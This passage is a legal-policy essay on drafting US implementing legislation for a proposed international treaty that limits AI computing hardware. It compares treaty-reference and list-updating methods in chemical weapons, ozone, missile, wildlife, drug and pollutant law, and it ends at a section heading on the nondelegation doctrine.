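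This definition has stayed current far better than the list. Anyone who made the new nerve agents as weapons before 2019 was already committing a crime, because the law depended on the maker's intent. The schedules instead identify the chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection, so an outdated list leaves no gap in the criminal ban.

The drawback is that the definition is broad, as *Bond v. United States* showed. Carol Anne Bond spread chemicals on her rival's door handles and pleaded guilty to possessing a chemical weapon, but reserved her right to appeal (Congressional Research Service, 2014). Under *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, the offense carries imprisonment for any term of years, and death or life imprisonment if someone dies. All nine justices threw out her conviction, but SCOTUSblog reports that they split over the reason. Six held that the statute did not cover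 what she did. The other three thought it did, but that applying it to her was unconstitutional.

Chief Justice Roberts, quoted in the New York Times, objected to a reading that "makes it a federal offense to poison goldfish". The majority's solution saved the statute, but readers can no longer tell from its text where it stops, so courts have to find the limit case by case. Eight months later, another appeals court upheld a conviction for using and possessing a chemical weapon because the statute still covered that defendant's conduct, according to FindLaw's *US v. Kimber* (2015).

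A chip statute would probably avoid the problem in *Bond*, where the majority was protecting the states' traditional responsibility for ordinary crimes such as assault. The states have no comparable claim to regulate computing clusters. But a statute that covered all "chips usable for AI" would have a worse problem. Almost every modern processor can run some AI model, so the definition would cover laptops as well as data centers. The chemical definition is also broad, but it is tolerable because intent narrows it, so a person can lawfully keep bleach for cleaning.

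Replacing "usable" with "intended for AI" would not help much. A student who bought a laptop to run a chatbot would be covered, while a company that owned thousands of chips for rendering films would not be covered until it started using them for AI. A duty to declare hardware has to apply before anyone misuses the hardware, and owners need to know in advance whether the duty applies to them.

The commentary by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring for any chips that "could be configured" for AI, but only above the capacity limit. Their agreement also presumes that unauthorized AI development beyond its training limits is aimed at superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. An American criminal statute could not simply copy that presumption, because prosecutors must prove intent when a crime requires it. Congress could instead make it a crime to exceed the limit, but the law would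 then depend on a numerical limit again.

The 2023 export rule combines the two approaches. It exempts chips from its lower limits if their makers did not design or market them for data centers, but no chip is exempt at a TPP of 4,800 or more. The RTX 4090 therefore needed a license even though it is a gaming card. A cluster definition that combined the approaches in the same way would cover a room of 48 RTX 4090s, which together have slightly more capacity than sixteen H100s.

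A purpose test would be more useful in a clause against evasion. Article V of the draft forbids governments from splitting up clusters to escape the definition, and Congress could make it an offense for a company to divide or move its chips for that reason. Prosecutors would have to prove the company's motive, which internal emails might show. Congress would not have to rewrite the clause each time the threshold changed.

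## Referring to the treaty annex as amended

The Clean Air Act still contains its outdated table of ozone limits, but its definition of the Montreal Protocol has kept up with the treaty since 1990 without further votes in Congress. Section 7671(9) of Title 42, in the U.S. Code (2021), defines the Protocol as the 1987 agreement "including adjustments adopted by Parties thereto and amendments that have entered into force." When the parties voted in 1997 to end methyl bromide production by 2005, the term "Montreal Protocol" in American law took in the new date too. (Congress stopped the movement for that one pesticide a year later, with its dated reference.)

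Wherever the act uses the term, a court reads it to mean the treaty text as it stands at the time of the dispute. The definition itself imposes no duty, so its effect depends on the provisions that use it. One of them allows EPA to exempt critical uses of methyl bromide only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol", so when the parties change the Protocol they also change how much EPA may permit. Another, section 7671m(b), makes the stricter one apply when the act and the Protocol conflict. EPA still writes the regulations that divide the permitted production among companies.

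Congress could give a chip reference more force by putting it in the prohibition itself. Suppose a statute required owners to declare all hardware covered by the treaty's definition as amended. If the treaty body then lowered the limit to eight, the company with sixteen H100s would break the law by leaving its servers undeclared on the day the change took effect, even though no US official had signed or published anything.

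A drafter can't safely leave "as amended" out of a reference to the treaty annex. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court interpreted a 1945 act that gave international organizations the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. The Court held that this immunity changed as the law on foreign governments changed, because the act referred to a general body of law. By contrast, it said, a reference to a particular statute by title or section normally adopts that statute as it stood when Congress referred to it. A named treaty annex looks more like a named statute than a body of law, so without "as amended", a court could well apply the annex as it stood when the domestic law was enacted.

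### What the ozone clause leaves out

The ozone clause covers adjustments and amendments. In its 2006 methyl bromide case, the D.C. Circuit declined to extend it to other acts of the parties, as the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had urged. The parties had agreed that the United States could use 8,942 metric tons of the pesticide in 2005 despite the ban, with 7,659 tons from new production and 1,283 from existing stocks. Under their decisions, governments were to allow new production only if existing stocks fell short and users had taken every feasible step to reduce their needs.

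EPA allowed the full 7,659 tons, although the country's stocks appeared to be at least as large as the 8,942 tons, and it also let other users draw on the stocks. Both sides accepted that the decisions were not adjustments. The environmental group argued that they were law anyway, because the Protocol itself allows exemptions to the extent that the parties "decide to permit" them. The judges replied that the decisions filled gaps in the Protocol rather than interpreting it, and that the Clean Air Act did not make them law. They imagined a fuel-saving treaty with Germany and France whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and thought nobody would say that the agreement had changed American law.

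The Protocol banned production unless the parties decided otherwise, so EPA could not have exempted any production consistently with it until they did. It is therefore a little odd that, in practice, the conditions they attached to their permission did not count.

A chip treaty could easily produce the same split. If the annex sets a limit of sixteen and the treaty body votes to replace that figure with eight, a reference to the annex as amended will incorporate the new limit, much as the ozone clause incorporated the 1997 adjustment, which rewrote an article of the Protocol. But if the annex sets the limit at "whatever number the Council decides", the number is never part of the text, and a company could cite the 2006 case to argue that it isn't law. Negotiators can avoid this by providing that each vote amends the annex. The draft chip treaty also depends on guidance about which processors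 count as AI chips, which may be harder to include in the annex because a treaty body would probably issue it as a decision.

### The missile list

The Arms Export Control Act refers to the annex of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a non-binding arrangement rather than a treaty. Exporting governments use this shared annex to restrict sales of missiles and missile parts. Section 2797c of Title 22 of the U.S. Code defines the annex as the regime's guidelines and its list of equipment and technology, "and any amendments thereto", so the Act's reference changes whenever the member governments revise the list. Congress did not specify how they must adopt a revision or when it takes effect under the Act, but they work by consensus, so the United States can block one.

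The same section describes the regime as a policy statement that seven governments, among them the Federal Republic of Germany, announced on 16 April 1987. The regime now has 35 members, but the old list does little harm because Congress separately defined an "adherent" as any country that participates.

Enforcement still depends on officials. An American company faces sanctions only after the President determines that it knowingly traded in an annex item in breach of American export rules. For items in category I, the most sensitive part of the annex, the President must then bar the company for at least two years from all government contracts and all licenses to export items on the United States Munitions List, according to the U.S. Code (2009). The President may also pursue the act's ordinary criminal penalties. But exporters check whether they need a license by consulting the control lists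 that the State and Commerce departments keep by regulation. If the member governments add a component to the annex and neither department adds it to a list, a company that ships it without a license may well have broken no American rule. Updating the definition automatically therefore does little for enforcement until the departments update their lists.

Congress also added to the annex's definition. Under the act, a missile is a category I system as the annex defines it "and any other unmanned delivery system of similar capability", so a manufacturer can't escape the act by building a similar system that the member governments have not yet listed. A chip statute could cover the listed chips and "any others of similar capability". That would have covered Nvidia's A800 and H800 much sooner, but chip owners would have to guess what counts as similar.

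### The wildlife appendices

The Endangered Species Act indicates much less clearly that its reference to a treaty includes later amendments. The act carries out the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), which lists protected animals and plants in three appendices. Congress defined the convention as the agreement signed on March 3, 1973, "and the appendices thereto", without mentioning later changes. Read on its own, that definition could cover only the 1973 lists.

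The prohibition probably makes up for the weakness in the definition. It makes trade in specimens unlawful if it is "contrary to the provisions of the Convention", and those provisions let the parties revise the two main appendices by a two-thirds vote. A change takes effect 90 days after the meeting for every party that has not entered a reservation, the convention's term for an objection. Someone who imports a newly listed parrot without the required papers is therefore acting contrary to the convention as it now operates. The Fish and Wildlife Service, which enforces the act for most species, reads it that way. Its regulations refer traders to the official list that the convention's secretariat keeps online, and its officials work on permits and inspections instead of reprinting the list.

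The Service's reading is sensible and has worked for decades, but a chip statute should not rely on that kind of interpretation. Congress could have settled the question by adding the words "as amended".

### Why a regulation can't follow a moving annex

An agency has less freedom than Congress to refer to the annex as amended. Federal agencies often use incorporation by reference to require companies to follow a technical standard that someone else publishes. This gives the outside text the force of law, as if the agency had printed it in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Director of the Federal Register, whose office publishes federal rules, must approve each use.

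*Incorporation by Reference* (2018), Part 51 of Title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, limits approval of an incorporation by reference to a single edition: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." The agency must state the publication's title, date and edition. FindLaw's January 2025 copy, *Code of Federal Regulations Title 1. General Provisions § 1.51.1 Policy*, has the same sentence, and the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition, still required a date and edition in August 2026. If the Commerce Department wrote a regulation that defined covered hardware by "the treaty annex as amended", it could at most incorporate the edition it had filed.

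The Office of the Federal Register adopted this strict approach after a period of confusion. In a 1979 notice, it complained that early editions of the Code contained many references to superseded material, while agencies were enforcing the later versions. A company could follow the Code exactly and still violate the version an agency was enforcing. From 1979 to 1982 the Office approved references for only a year at a time, then dropped the one-year limit as impractical.

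References now tend to become outdated instead. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) explains that only the agency that issued a regulation can update it to cite a newer edition, and reports a commenter's claim that two-thirds of the incorporated standards dated from 1995 or earlier.

To update the reference, the agency has to publish a notice of the change, amend the Code, put the new text on file and notify the Director. It must also request approval at least 20 working days before it submits a final rule for publication, and the Office of the Federal Register's *IBR Handbook* (2018) ruled out any expedited or emergency review. Twenty working days is about 28 calendar days, and an emergency change under the draft chip treaty can lapse after 30, so the agency could submit its rule roughly two days before the change expired, at the earliest.

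Part 51 contains no exception for treaties, but an agency can avoid the problem by citing a section of the U.S. Code, which the handbook does not treat as incorporation by reference. If Congress defined covered hardware in the implementing statute by the treaty annex as amended, the Commerce Department could write a regulation in which covered hardware "has the meaning given in" that section. The regulatory definition would then change with the statutory one, and the authority to follow the annex would rightly come from Congress.

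Other possible exceptions are narrower:

- The Code of Federal Regulations allows an agency to refer to another agency's rules instead of printing them if a statute requires the reference. Congress could use this to make customs officers apply the Commerce Department's chip list, but it doesn't extend to a treaty annex.
- For required material with a legal citation other than the usual statutory and regulatory ones, the 2018 handbook told agencies to ask the Office. A treaty might qualify, though the handbook doesn't mention treaties.
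- The Office refuses to approve websites whose content changes dynamically. A treaty body that kept its chip list as a live database would have to issue a dated copy before an American agency could incorporate it.

The wildlife regulations can refer to an online list, probably because the statute itself prohibits the trade and the regulations only direct traders to the list.

### Which changes count, and from when

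A chip statute might define covered hardware as "hardware to which the Treaty applies, including any change to its definitions that is in force for the United States". Each part of that wording settles a question that Congress would otherwise leave to the courts.

The word "definitions" matters because the draft chip treaty puts the figure of sixteen in Article II, not in an annex, so a statute that referred only to "the annex as amended" would not cover it. Congress may also want to name the procedures whose results it accepts, such as ordinary Council votes under Article III, and leave out the agency's technical guidance. It set a similar limit in the missile law, which gives some weight to international understandings with other countries. In 1999 Congress provided that understandings concluded after 1 January 2000 count only if they contain specific commitments.

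Drafters can easily choose the wrong moment for a treaty change to enter domestic law. The ozone clause includes adjustments once the parties have "adopted" them, but amendments only once they have "entered into force". Adjustments bind governments only some months after the vote (nearly eight for those adopted in December 1995), so the American definition can include changes that do not yet bind the United States. This did little harm for ozone, because the control dates were usually years away. Under the same wording, a lower chip limit with no start date would apply to an American company as soon as the treaty body adopted it, perhaps eight months before any foreign competitor had to comply.

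The phrase "for the United States" excludes amendments that other countries have ratified and the United States has not. The Clean Air Act's ozone clause lacks this phrase. The Kigali amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons (a family of refrigerants) to the Protocol, entered into force in January 2019, nearly four years before the United States ratified it. Read literally, the Act's definition included the amendment during that time. Congress evidently did not rely on that reading, since it passed a separate statute on hydrofluorocarbons in December 2020.

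### Emergency orders

An emergency order by the Director-General would be in force for the United States immediately, so the wording above would include it. A clause modeled on the ozone definition, which refers to adjustments "adopted by Parties", would exclude it because the Director-General is not a party.

If the order counts, the company with sixteen H100s becomes subject to regulation overnight, and stops being subject to it on the thirty-first day if the Council does nothing. Congress would have to specify whether prosecutors can still charge the company in month three for failing to declare its servers in month one. If the order doesn't count, the United States is in breach of the treaty for up to thirty days, in the very cases the Director-General considered urgent. As a compromise, Congress could make emergency orders require owners to keep their chips where they are, with no duty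 to declare them until the Council has voted.

### Looser limits

A plain reference follows the treaty in both directions. If the Council lowered the limit to eight and later raised it to a hundred, American companies would benefit from the increase. Congress may not want that. It could instead cap the limit, so that the statute applies at sixteen or at the treaty's figure, whichever is lower, or adopt a ratchet, so that the strictest figure the treaty has ever contained continues to apply. The table shows a limit, measured in H100-equivalents, that the Council changes three times.

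| The treaty's limit | Plain reference | Capped at sixteen | Ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 at the start | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Lowered to 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Raised to 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Raised to 100 | 100 | 16 | 8 |

The cap resembles the Clean Air Act's rule that the stricter of the statute and the Protocol governs. It lets the treaty body correct its mistakes within a range that Congress has approved, and it seems the best default of the three. The ratchet looks tougher, but if emergency orders counted, a single order cutting the limit to four would bind American companies permanently, even after the Council had let the order lapse.

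### Objection and withdrawal

A reference to changes "in force for the United States" also works whether or not a treaty lets states refuse changes. Under a treaty like the whaling convention, a change would not apply to American companies if the United States objected to it in time. The draft chip treaty does not let states opt out of the Council's vote, so a change would apply to American companies even if the American delegate voted against it. Congress could limit the reference to changes the United States had supported, but the country would then break the treaty whenever the other members outvoted it.

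When a government has 90 days to object to an amendment, an official changes domestic law by missing the deadline or deciding to let it pass. Under the Endangered Species Act, the Secretary of State must report the reasons for such inaction to Congress if the United States votes against listing a species in either of the two main CITES appendices and then enters no reservation.

Drafters most often forget to provide for withdrawal, and neither the ozone definition nor the missile definition covers it. A statute stays in force when the United States leaves a treaty, so a plain reference to the annex as amended would bind American companies to changes adopted by a body on which their government no longer sat. Adding "in force for the United States" would make the definition unclear, because after withdrawal no change is in force for the United States. A court might conclude that the definition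 covered no chips, or that the limit had gone back from eight to the original sixteen.

If Congress let the domestic duties lapse on withdrawal from the treaty, a President who disliked the chip law could end those duties alone, because Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. The safer wording freezes the definition as it stood on the last day of membership, making it a dated reference from then on.

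## Having an official update the list

American makers of chemicals and medicines rarely need to read a treaty annex, because officials copy its changes into lists in federal regulations. When lists are updated by rule, an American official has to sign every new duty, and a company can look up the current limit and its starting date in one place. But the domestic list can trail the treaty by months or years.

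If a chip treaty's parties lower the limit from sixteen H100s to eight, the change reaches the company with two servers in five steps. The treaty body adopts the new figure, which comes into force for the United States on some date. An event named in the statute, the domestic trigger, prompts an official to act. The trigger could be the vote, the treaty body's notice to governments, or the day the change takes effect. The official, perhaps the Secretary of Commerce, writes a rule or an order that replaces 253,440 TPP in the domestic list with 126,720. The government publishes the rule or order in the Federal Register, its daily journal, which gives the public legal notice. On the effective date printed there, the company has to declare its servers.

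To make a rule, an agency usually publishes a proposal, invites comments and then publishes a final version at least 30 days before it takes effect, unless an exemption applies. An order, in the statutes discussed here, is a shorter document that Congress lets an official issue without most of those steps, which can save a year or more. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs both the chip export rules and the chemical weapons rules for industry, proposed a general revision of the chemical weapons rules on 7 December 2004. The revision took effect on 27 April 2006, nearly 17 months later (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006).

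### May, shall, and shall unless

The verb in the statute determines what happens if the official does nothing. If the Secretary "may" update the list, she can leave the limit at sixteen for any reason or none, which puts the United States in breach of the treaty even though no one has broken American law. If she "shall" update it, she has no choice about the number, and someone harmed by a long delay could ask a court to order her to act. "Shall unless" requires her to follow the treaty except on grounds that Congress lists, such as a timely U.S. objection.

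An exception in the implementing statute does not permit a breach if it matches a right under the treaty, such as the right to object under the whaling convention. The draft chip treaty contains no such right, so any exception in its implementing statute would permit a breach. Under Scher and colleagues' version, Congress could make the exception apply when the United States has used its veto in the Council.

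### Nerve agents: 214 days late

For chemical weapons, Congress used more than one method in a single act. Besides the fixed lists of 1998, the definitions in the U.S. Code state that toxic chemicals identified for inspection "are listed in schedules contained in the Annex on Chemicals", without giving a date. They also define an "unscheduled" organic chemical as one that appears on no schedule in that annex. For reporting, section 401 of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* directs the State Department to ensure that regulations require records and reports from anyone who makes, uses or trades "a chemical substance that is subject to the Convention". That phrase is broad enough to cover chemicals the parties add later, so officials could extend the reporting rules to new nerve agents that Congress had never put on its own list.

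The act authorizes the President to carry out the act and the convention, and directs him to name the agencies that will "issue, amend, or revise" the regulations. Executive Order 13128 of June 1999 gave much of that work to Commerce. The act is not the legal basis for all of the regulations, however. As the bureau explained in 2006, Commerce restricts chemical imports under the President's emergency economic powers, and Commerce and State restrict exports under their export control laws. A chip treaty with duties on owning, importing and exporting chips could likewise leave officials relying on several laws unless Congress put all three powers in one statute.

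An official who updates the list also changes what counts as a crime. Under the 1998 act, anyone who willfully fails to file a report that the regulations require can face a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, and a person who does so knowingly can go to prison for up to a year. (The Supreme Court accepted a comparable arrangement for drugs in *Touby v. United States*.)

The United States had plenty of warning about the nerve agents. It had proposed some of the additions with Canada and the Netherlands, and the convention's Director-General had finished evaluating that proposal by 14 December 2018. The parties approved the changes on 27 November 2019 by the convention's easier route, and the Senate had consented to the treaty on condition that the President report such proposals to it. *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020),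 from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, gives the later dates. The Director-General notified governments on 10 December 2019, and the changes came into force for every party 180 days later, on 7 June 2020.

The American rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021) took effect on 7 January 2021, 394 days after the notice and 214 days after the treaty change came into force. The 180 days between the notice and the change were long enough to write the rule, but nothing obliged officials to start when the notice arrived. The act says that regulations must follow "expeditiously" but sets no date.

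The treaty's deadlines still applied during those seven months. By 2 October 2020, governments had to declare any facilities that were already working with the new chemicals and meant to continue. That was 97 days before the chemicals appeared in the American regulations. By 31 March 2021, governments had to report all declarable activity since 7 June 2020. An American laboratory with anything to report would have had to reconstruct seven months of work from records that the regulations had not required it to keep.

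The delay probably did little damage, since few laboratories handle these substances and using them as weapons was already a crime. A delay would matter more for chips because the right limit keeps changing. If it falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a new limit of eight H100s that took effect domestically 214 days late would by then need to be about four.

The convention's text does not specify what facilities must declare after a change to the list, so the OPCW based its guidance on the rules for new members. The guidance distinguishes facilities by whether their governments had already declared them and whether they were already working with the new chemicals. A declared facility that had already begun such work could continue while its government amended the paperwork, although planned changes normally need 180 days' notice. If inspectors found unreported activity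 before the first annual report was due, they would note it without legal consequences. The draft chip treaty has no such provisions for owners whose hardware becomes covered when the definition changes. An official who updates the domestic list can add them, for instance by giving newly covered owners 60 days to declare, but only if the statute allows it. A company that followed a 60-day American grace period would not break American law, even if the treaty had required the declaration immediately.

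### Mixtures: more than thirteen years late

The second case concerns mixtures that contain one of three chemicals on part A of Schedule 2: amiton, a nerve agent; BZ, which incapacitates people; and PFIB, a poisonous waste product from making the ingredients of fluorinated plastics. The convention leaves the Conference of all the parties to set guidelines on how dilute a mixture must be before companies can ignore it. American regulations counted only mixtures containing 30 percent or more of one of these chemicals.

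The Conference settled the question in decision C-14/DEC.4, at its session of 30 November to 4 December 2009. A mixture with 1 percent or less of the chemical needs no declaration. A mixture with between 1 and 10 percent needs none if the plant's annual quantity of the chemical stays below ten times the normal declaration threshold. The Conference asked governments to implement this as soon as practicable, in line with their domestic legal processes. The United States did so on 3 July 2023, thirteen years and seven months later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023).

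Even then the bureau couldn't adopt the treaty body's figure. It lowered the American threshold only from 30 percent to 10, because section 402 of the 1998 act forbids anyone to require reports or routine inspections for mixtures with less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical. A plant that handles twenty times the declaration amount in a 5 percent mixture is declarable under the Conference's guidelines, but no American official can make its owner report it. Congress set the 10 percent minimum eleven years before the parties chose their figure, and only Congress can remove it.

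The bureau was able to set a lower threshold for the same three chemicals when it regulated trade. Its 2006 rule banned trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the convention, and it exempted mixtures containing these three only at concentrations of 1 percent or less. The act's 10 percent floor did not prevent this because it covers reports and inspections, and the bureau imposed the trade bans under other powers.

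Very little was at stake, which must explain some of the delay. Amiton and BZ were already subject to the State Department's arms export rules, and the companies that produce PFIB already undergo inspections under other provisions. The bureau expected few, if any, new reports. It skipped the usual public comment partly because, it said, the public interest required action "without further delay", though more than thirteen years had already passed. Still, a duty that officials can neglect for so long is weak, even if little depends on it, and a court would have struggled to say when the department had stopped acting expeditiously.

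The case also shows an advantage of having an official update the list by rule instead of having the statute refer to the treaty annex as amended. C-14/DEC.4 fills a gap in the treaty, as the methyl bromide conditions did, so a statutory reference to the annex might well not have covered it. Once an American official had put the new figure into a regulation, its status under the treaty hardly mattered to the companies. This may be the best reason to have an official update the list under a chip treaty, since guidance on what counts as an AI chip might come as decisions like C-14/DEC.4.

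A fixed number elsewhere in the act can undo that advantage. Members of Congress who wanted to protect small businesses might add a clause exempting anyone with fewer than ten H100s from ever filing a declaration. The clause would have no effect while the treaty's limit was sixteen. If the limit fell to eight, the Secretary could lower the domestic threshold only to ten, even if the statute said she "shall" follow the treaty.

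### The drug clause

The strongest "shall" is in the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which sorts drugs into five schedules, with the tightest controls on Schedule I. Its treaty clause, section 811(d) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, bypasses a demanding procedure. Normally the Attorney General "may by rule" add a drug to a schedule after finding that people are likely to abuse it. He must first ask the Secretary of Health and Human Services for a scientific and medical evaluation. If the Secretary recommends against control, the Attorney General cannot proceed. Otherwise he must offer a formal hearing and make findings about the drug's medical use and its potential to cause dependence.

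Under section 811(d)(1), if control of a drug "is required by United States obligations" under certain treaties, the Attorney General "shall issue an order" controlling it, without the findings, medical evaluation or hearing otherwise required. He still chooses the schedule he "deems most appropriate" to carry out the obligation, because the treaty's schedules don't correspond to the American ones. Harper-Avilla (2025) notes in *International Drug Treaties and the CSA*, a presentation for the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), that most substances in the treaty's Schedule I are in the American Schedule II. The DEA exercises the Attorney General's powers under this section.

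The main treaty covered is the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, which has 183 parties and controls 141 drugs. The United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs adds and removes drugs on the advice of the World Health Organization. The Commission has only 53 voting members, so most parties have no seat, but its vote can oblige an American official to make possession of a new drug a federal crime. *The Controlled Substances Act* (2023), an article in the Washington University Law Review, argues that the clause creating this obligation offends nondelegation principles more than any other.

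Congress limited the clause to treaties in effect on 27 October 1970. (DEA's regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, gives 1 May 1971 instead, but that makes no practical difference because the next drug treaty came into force in 1976.) Those treaties' lists can still change, so a drug that the Commission adds today triggers the duty. A chip statute could do the same. Congress would name the one treaty it had read and let that treaty's numbers change, but it would have to vote again to cover a successor treaty.

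The clause also applies only to tightening controls. The Attorney General must issue an order "controlling" a drug, but nothing requires him to release one when the Commission drops it from the list. To loosen controls, he has to use the ordinary procedure, with its evaluation and hearing. Under a similar clause for chips, a reduction from sixteen to eight would take effect by order, but an increase back to sixteen would need a full rule. This would give Congress much of the protection of a ratchet while still allowing reductions to be reversed.

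The D.C. Circuit narrowed the clause in *NORML v. DEA* (1977), a case about marijuana. It held that the treaty obligation sets a minimum, so where more than one American schedule would satisfy the treaty, the Attorney General must still obtain the medical evaluation before choosing among them. A chip statute would rarely raise this problem when the treaty states a number, but it could when the treaty requires "appropriate" security at a data center.

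### A second drug treaty, with an exit

Congress was more cautious with the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971, which covers drugs such as LSD and diazepam. Before the United States ratified it in 1980, Congress added a longer procedure to section 811(d). Of the three verbs, "shall unless" comes closest to describing this procedure, which starts well before the treaty body votes.

When the United Nations notifies the State Department that the WHO has information that might justify a change, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must publish the notice in the Federal Register and take comments on the science. When the Commission proposes to decide, the Secretary publishes a summary and takes comments again. The Secretary then sends the State Department a recommendation, which binds the American delegate in the negotiations. A drug company can therefore object while the American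 position is still open. Under the chemical weapons procedure, a company could do that only if officials chose to ask. An ordinary rule for chips would be too slow after a vote, so Congress could likewise require officials to take comments before the vote.

If the Commission adds a drug, the Secretary checks whether existing American controls already satisfy the treaty. If they do not, and the Secretary agrees with the decision, the Attorney General starts the ordinary scheduling procedure. If that procedure will not finish in time, the Attorney General "shall issue a temporary order" that puts the drug in Schedule IV or V, the two mildest American schedules, and exempts it from every control that the treaty doesn't require. The temporary order expires when the permanent controls take effect.

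If the Secretary disagrees with the Commission, he can still recommend more controls if public health needs them. He can also ask the State Department to send the United Nations a notice of qualified acceptance. The convention allows this notice, which reduces a government's duties without cancelling them. He can also request a review by the Economic and Social Council. If he takes either of the last two steps, the Attorney General must still impose the minimum controls, but the order imposing them expires if the review reverses the Commission's decision. The Secretary's disagreement therefore lowers the level of control without putting the United States in breach of the convention.

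| Law | What sets off the duty | What the official must do | If the official disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Substances Act, ordinary procedure | Nothing: the Attorney General, the health secretary or a petitioner can start it | "May" add the drug by rule | Nothing happens |
| Section 811(d)(1), treaties in effect in October 1970 | A treaty obligation to control the drug | "Shall" issue an order | He can choose only among schedules that satisfy the treaty |
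| Section 811(d)(2) to (4), the 1971 convention | Notice of a decision to list or move a drug | "Shall" seek controls, with a temporary order if time runs out | A qualified acceptance and minimum controls |
| Chemical weapons act of 1998 | A substance becomes subject to the convention | "Shall" ensure regulations "expeditiously" | The act gives no ground for refusing, and no deadline |

The temporary order is the part most worth copying, because no ordinary rule could reach companies within the 30 days of an emergency change under the draft chip treaty. With a temporary order, a Secretary could put the new limit into effect within days, cancel the order if the Council let the change lapse, and prepare a permanent rule in the meantime. Temporary orders for drugs require that interested people first have a chance to comment, so a chip statute would have to shorten or drop that step.

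### Lists that bind nobody

An official can also bring a list into domestic law when the list itself is not legally binding. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 with help from technology that other countries had supplied for peaceful use. Its members, now nearly fifty governments, agree by consensus on two sets of guidelines. One covers reactors, nuclear fuel and equipment made for nuclear work, and the other covers dual-use goods, such as precise machine tools and special alloys, that a bomb program could also use. Each government makes a political commitment to apply the guidelines through its own licensing laws, so a change to the group's lists does not block any shipment until national officials update their own. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the equipment made for nuclear work, and the Commerce Department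 handles most of the dual-use goods.

The Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials, works in the same way. Its members adopted changes at their plenary meeting in June 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Federal Register Notices 2021* (2021) lists the American rule that clarified the Commerce Control List to reflect them. The rule appeared on 7 January 2021, about a year and a half after the meeting, in the same issue as the nerve agent rule. The United States had been obliged to control the nerve agents since the previous June, while no treaty required the Australia Group change, so an international obligation did not by itself get the nerve agent rule published first.

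| Change | Treaty body or group acted | American rule published | Delay after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agents added to Schedule 1 | 27 November 2019 | 7 January 2021 | 407 days |
| Lower limit for Schedule 2A mixtures | By 4 December 2009 | 3 July 2023 | 13 years and 7 months |
| Australia Group clarifications | June 2019 | 7 January 2021 | About 18 months |

Consensus gives every member a veto. India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016 and is still not a member, chiefly because China has objected. When a member blocks a proposed change to a control list, the old list stays in place. This has become a problem in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar group for conventional arms and dual-use technology. Western officials have accused Russia, a member, of blocking additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

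In September 2024 the Commerce Department imposed new controls on quantum computers, some chip-making equipment and the technology for an advanced type of transistor, without waiting any longer for the Wassenaar group to agree. It exempted exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls from the license requirement. The department could act alone because its export powers do not depend on any group's list. If Congress had told officials to control only what the Wassenaar members listed, one member's refusal would have blocked changes to American law as well as to the group's list.

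A chip treaty run by a council of the United States and China could easily reach the same deadlock. If the two governments could not agree to lower the limit, a statute saying only that the Secretary "shall" match the treaty would leave her nothing to do. Congress could add that she "may" set a stricter American limit in the meantime. It might not do so, since it refused to go further than the Montreal Protocol on methyl bromide.

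### The thirteenth pollutant

The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants shows what happens when Congress cannot agree whether an official may or must update a list. The convention, concluded in 2001, restricts chemicals that persist for years, travel long distances and accumulate in animals and people. It first covered twelve, including DDT and PCBs, and allows the parties to add more. The United States signed it in May 2001, and President George W. Bush sent it to the Senate the following year. American law had already banned or restricted the original twelve, so the disagreement was mainly about chemicals added later.

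A new listing under the convention normally binds every party that does not opt out within a year, but a government may declare when it joins that new listings will bind it only if it ratifies each one. The United States could have made that declaration and kept control over which new listings bound it, but it would still have needed a domestic procedure for the listings it accepted.

The administration's 2002 draft legislation covered the twelve chemicals but included no such procedure. Environmental groups and their allies in Congress wanted a new listing to require EPA to act, or at least to decide publicly by a deadline, because they feared the agency would otherwise do nothing. The chemical industry and its supporters wanted EPA to remain free to decline, and to weigh the costs of a ban against its benefits under American standards, so that foreign governments would not set American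 chemical policy. Rival House bills in the mid-2000s still divided along these lines. Congress passed none of them, and the United States has never ratified the treaty.

The convention now covers more than thirty chemicals, and EPA has dealt with some of the additions under its general powers. The parties listed the flame retardant decaBDE in 2017, and EPA restricted it in January 2021. Supporters of "may" wording can fairly point out that American policy moved in the same direction without a treaty trigger. But the United States attends the meetings as an observer and has no vote on which chemicals are added next.

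The same dispute would come up much more often with chips, because a chip limit that tracked algorithmic progress would have to change about every year, while the Stockholm parties add a few chemicals every two years or so. Members of Congress who distrust the treaty body would want the law to say that the official "may" update the list. The other governments, which would be inspecting their own data centers in return, would have good reason to insist on "shall". The psychotropics procedure is a possible compromise because it commits the United States to a minimum, gives the public a hearing before the vote and lets an American official bind the American delegate.

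## Can Congress let an official follow the treaty?

The choice between "may" and "shall" matters only if the Constitution lets an official change the list at all. Suppose a chip statute provides that "the Secretary shall revise the threshold to conform to the annex" and makes knowingly failing to declare covered hardware punishable by prison. After the treaty's limit falls from sixteen H100s to eight, the Secretary of Commerce updates the list, and prosecutors charge the company that owns two servers. Its lawyers will argue that Congress never voted for a limit of eight, and that the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress.

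That argument against the Secretary's role would very probably fail under the test courts use now, but it would do better under the stricter test that Justice Neil Gorsuch has proposed. The company would have a separate objection to an international body choosing the number.

### The intelligible principle

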